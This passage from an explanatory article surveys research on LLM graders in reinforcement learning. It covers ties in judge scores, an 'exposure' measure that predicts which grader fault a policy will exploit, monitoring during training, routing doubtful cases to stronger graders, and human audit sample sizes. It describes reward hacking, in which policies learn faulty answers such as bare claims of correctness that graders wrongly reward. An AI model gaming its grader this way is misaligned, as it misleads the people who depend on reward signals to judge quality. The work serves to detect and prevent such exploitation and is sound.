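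In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over random ones.

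Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg found a gap between the two correlations for all five graders in a smaller test on 500 prompts:

| Grader | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
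| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Easy comparisons can make a grader look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at ranking the original four. A pilot resembled GRPO more closely because all four responses came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the grader's picks achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, too few for a reliable figure.

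Asking GPT-5 to choose directly between two responses reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of possible gain from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates and a strict token limit, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Landesberg trained no policies, and the dataset's reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality.

Reducing ties can help training even when it makes individual verdicts less accurate. For *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and science questions with rubrics. The grader either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the grader, the 0-to-10 scale agreed less often with the majority of three stronger models, but it produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because it left fewer ties within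 each group of responses. Most gains were small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench.

### Predicting which fault the policy will exploit

A grader's worst fault does no harm if the policy never produces a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine a measurement of the grader with one of the policy. They call the result a fault's exposure:

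exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the fault × false-positive rate

A grader's false-positive rate for a fault is the share of responses with that fault that it accepts as good. If the policy writes 256 responses per step, a fault that appears in 2% of them and gets past the grader 61% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times per step. A fault that appears in 1% of them and gets past the grader 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. The policy should learn the first fault sooner because it is rewarded more often, even though the grader misses the second at a higher rate.

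Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven graders that compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 known kinds of fault, such as empty text or a bare claim to be correct. The policy produced these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with faulty ones. They varied how often each fault appeared.

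Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced each fault and how often the grader accepted it. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy exploited at least one fault in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Measured before training | First fault predicted correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
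| Grader's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a fault the policy exploited above one it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. It covers the 24 runs with the four main graders. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy, which is a single number for each grader and can't distinguish one fault from another. Even so, a more accurate grader was not necessarily safer. Policies exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three.

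The researchers then planted only two faults at a time, choosing pairs in which the fault with the higher exposure was either less common or less likely to get past the grader. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which fault the model exploited first and the range of steps in which exploitation began. For the example above, their timing formula puts the start of exploitation at about step 90 for the first fault and step 120 for the second. In the six runs, however, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula's central estimate.

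Fixing one fault may only lead the policy to exploit another. In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to automatically reject outputs with one fault. In three of those runs, exposure correctly predicted which other fault the policy would exploit. Where they blocked the fault that had come first in the original run, exploitation started only 10 to 20 steps later.

Exposure also doesn't predict which fault a long run will end with. In six runs, a second fault spread after the first, and each time the grader accepted the second fault more often than the first. Once most responses in a group contain the first fault, responses with a fault that the grader accepts more often tend to earn above-average rewards.

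All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. When few honest answers are correct, a faulty response that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group to get a reward. The advantage of such a response was about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

These results come from one small policy, planted faults and answers that a program can check. A larger policy might find faults outside the 14 kinds, and planting faults poorly imitates how they arise naturally. Applying the method to style would also require a different measure, since a grader doesn't simply accept or reject a stock phrase. A developer could multiply how often the phrase appears by how many more points the grader gives it than people do. That seems reasonable, but the experiments don't test it.

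### Watching the policy during training

An audit before training can't cover habits the policy hasn't developed yet. Three kinds of evidence can reveal those habits during the run, and none should be used in the reward.

A held-out grader supplies a reference reward and should come from a different model family than the training grader. Zhang and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b for evaluation only, but they had trained half of their policies with gpt-oss-20b as the grader, a smaller model from the same family that may share its preferences. Using a different family doesn't guarantee a reliable reference, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the made-up refusals misled both GPT-4.1 and the gold-standard grader.

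Human readers should also compare responses from the current policy with an earlier version's responses to the same prompts, in random order and without knowing which is which. The prompts should be new to the policy, and the readers shouldn't be the people who designed the grader. Most of the pairs should be chosen at random, since a developer who looks only at low-scoring responses will miss bad responses that the grader scored highly.

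A program can also track the length, headings, sentence length and common phrases of every response with very little computation. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical responses nearly tripled in length during training, and the sentences in Meta's stories doubled in length, so both changes would have been obvious on a chart. Such changes aren't necessarily faults, but people reading the responses then know what to look for. The self-internalization gap and CHERRL's detection agent can provide further warnings.

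### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger grader

A developer who can't afford to run a strong grader on every response can reserve it for the responses a cheap grader is likely to get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the cheap grader then has to flag those responses itself, and that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

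*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses. The model also estimates how unlike its training data the responses are, and this estimate is used instead of asking the model how sure it is. The method sends pairs that are unfamiliar enough to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It ignores uncertainty that arises because people would disagree about a pair, since a stronger grader can't do much about that.

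The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the strong grader judges a given share of pairs.

| Share sent to the strong grader | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. It took 43% of the extra time that sending every pair would have taken, because DeepSeek-R1 was slower on the harder pairs.

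The benefit in training was smaller. Policies trained on the cheap grader alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending about as many random pairs gave 28.5%. Xu and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts for a single pass, so these results provide little evidence about whether routing prevents reward hacking in a long run.

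The method depends on a good measure of uncertainty, and the variation between repeated readings was a weak one in Lail and Markham's tests. Any measure of uncertainty will miss errors that the cheap grader makes with confidence. If flattering letters were common in that grader's training data, its uncertainty about them will be low, and they will never be sent to the strong grader. A developer should therefore also send the strong grader some pairs chosen at random.

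### How many human judgements a grader can replace

Human comparisons are expensive, but a small number of them can be used to correct a grader's results on a much larger set of prompts. Suppose a grader picks the new policy's response on 70% of 10,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts that people have also judged, the grader picks the new policy's response 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The grader overstates the new policy's win rate by 12 points on those 200 prompts, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 58%.

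Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much this kind of correction can save. Even with unlimited verdicts from the grader, n human judgements are worth at most

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. They prove that if the grader is right no more often than the policy it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5. The grader can then at best halve the number of human judgements needed. In their tests the saving was usually smaller, and it exceeded half mainly when a strong model graded a much weaker one. A larger saving is also possible when judging a task is much easier than doing it.

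The formula still applies to comparisons between two similar policies, although they don't quite fit the theorem's assumption, because each policy wins about half the time and a grader may agree with people more often than that. If the grader agrees with people 80% of the time and its errors favour neither policy, ρ is 0.6, and 500 human judgements are worth about 780. At 85% agreement, they are worth about 980.

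Even a grader with high agreement needs the correction. If a grader agrees with people on 85% of comparisons but all its errors favour the same policy, its estimate of the win rate is off by 15 points. The bias can also change as the policy changes, so Dorner and colleagues' method needs new human judgements for every version of the policy.

### An audit in six steps

Putting these checks in order gives a workable audit. The sample sizes in the first two steps are suggestions.

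1. The starting policy writes eight responses to each of 500 prompts like those it will train on. This gives 4,000 responses, the number that Lyu and colleagues used to measure how often each fault occurred.
2. People compare two responses to each prompt. The developer counts how often the grader makes the same choice and how often it gives a tie. With 500 pairs, the measured agreement should be within about four points of the true figure.
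3. The developer lists likely faults, counts them in the 4,000 responses and uses counterfactual pairs to measure how much the grader overrates each one. Faults that are both common and overrated need fixing first. After each fix, the developer measures the remaining faults again.
4. During training, a program tracks style, a held-out grader scores samples, and a stronger grader judges the uncertain pairs and some random ones.
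5. At regular intervals, people compare the current policy's responses with those of the last version that passed, without knowing which is which.
6. If people prefer the older version, the developer returns to it, adds the new fault to the list and repeats the audit from the first step.

The fifth step needs more judgements than developers might expect. If the two versions are equally good, people should prefer the current one 50% of the time. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 45%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula gives

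n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 783

Each judgement should be on a different prompt, because five people's opinions of one letter provide less information than one opinion on each of five letters. With the correction above and a grader that agrees with people 80% of the time, about 500 human judgements would be enough. Comparing each version with a third model, instead of comparing the two versions directly, would take about 1,565 judgements per version.

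Detecting a ten-point drop takes only about 194 judgements, so a developer could use that many for routine checks and save the full 783 for the version that people will use. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. With five independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, so a developer should confirm a bad result on new prompts before abandoning a run.
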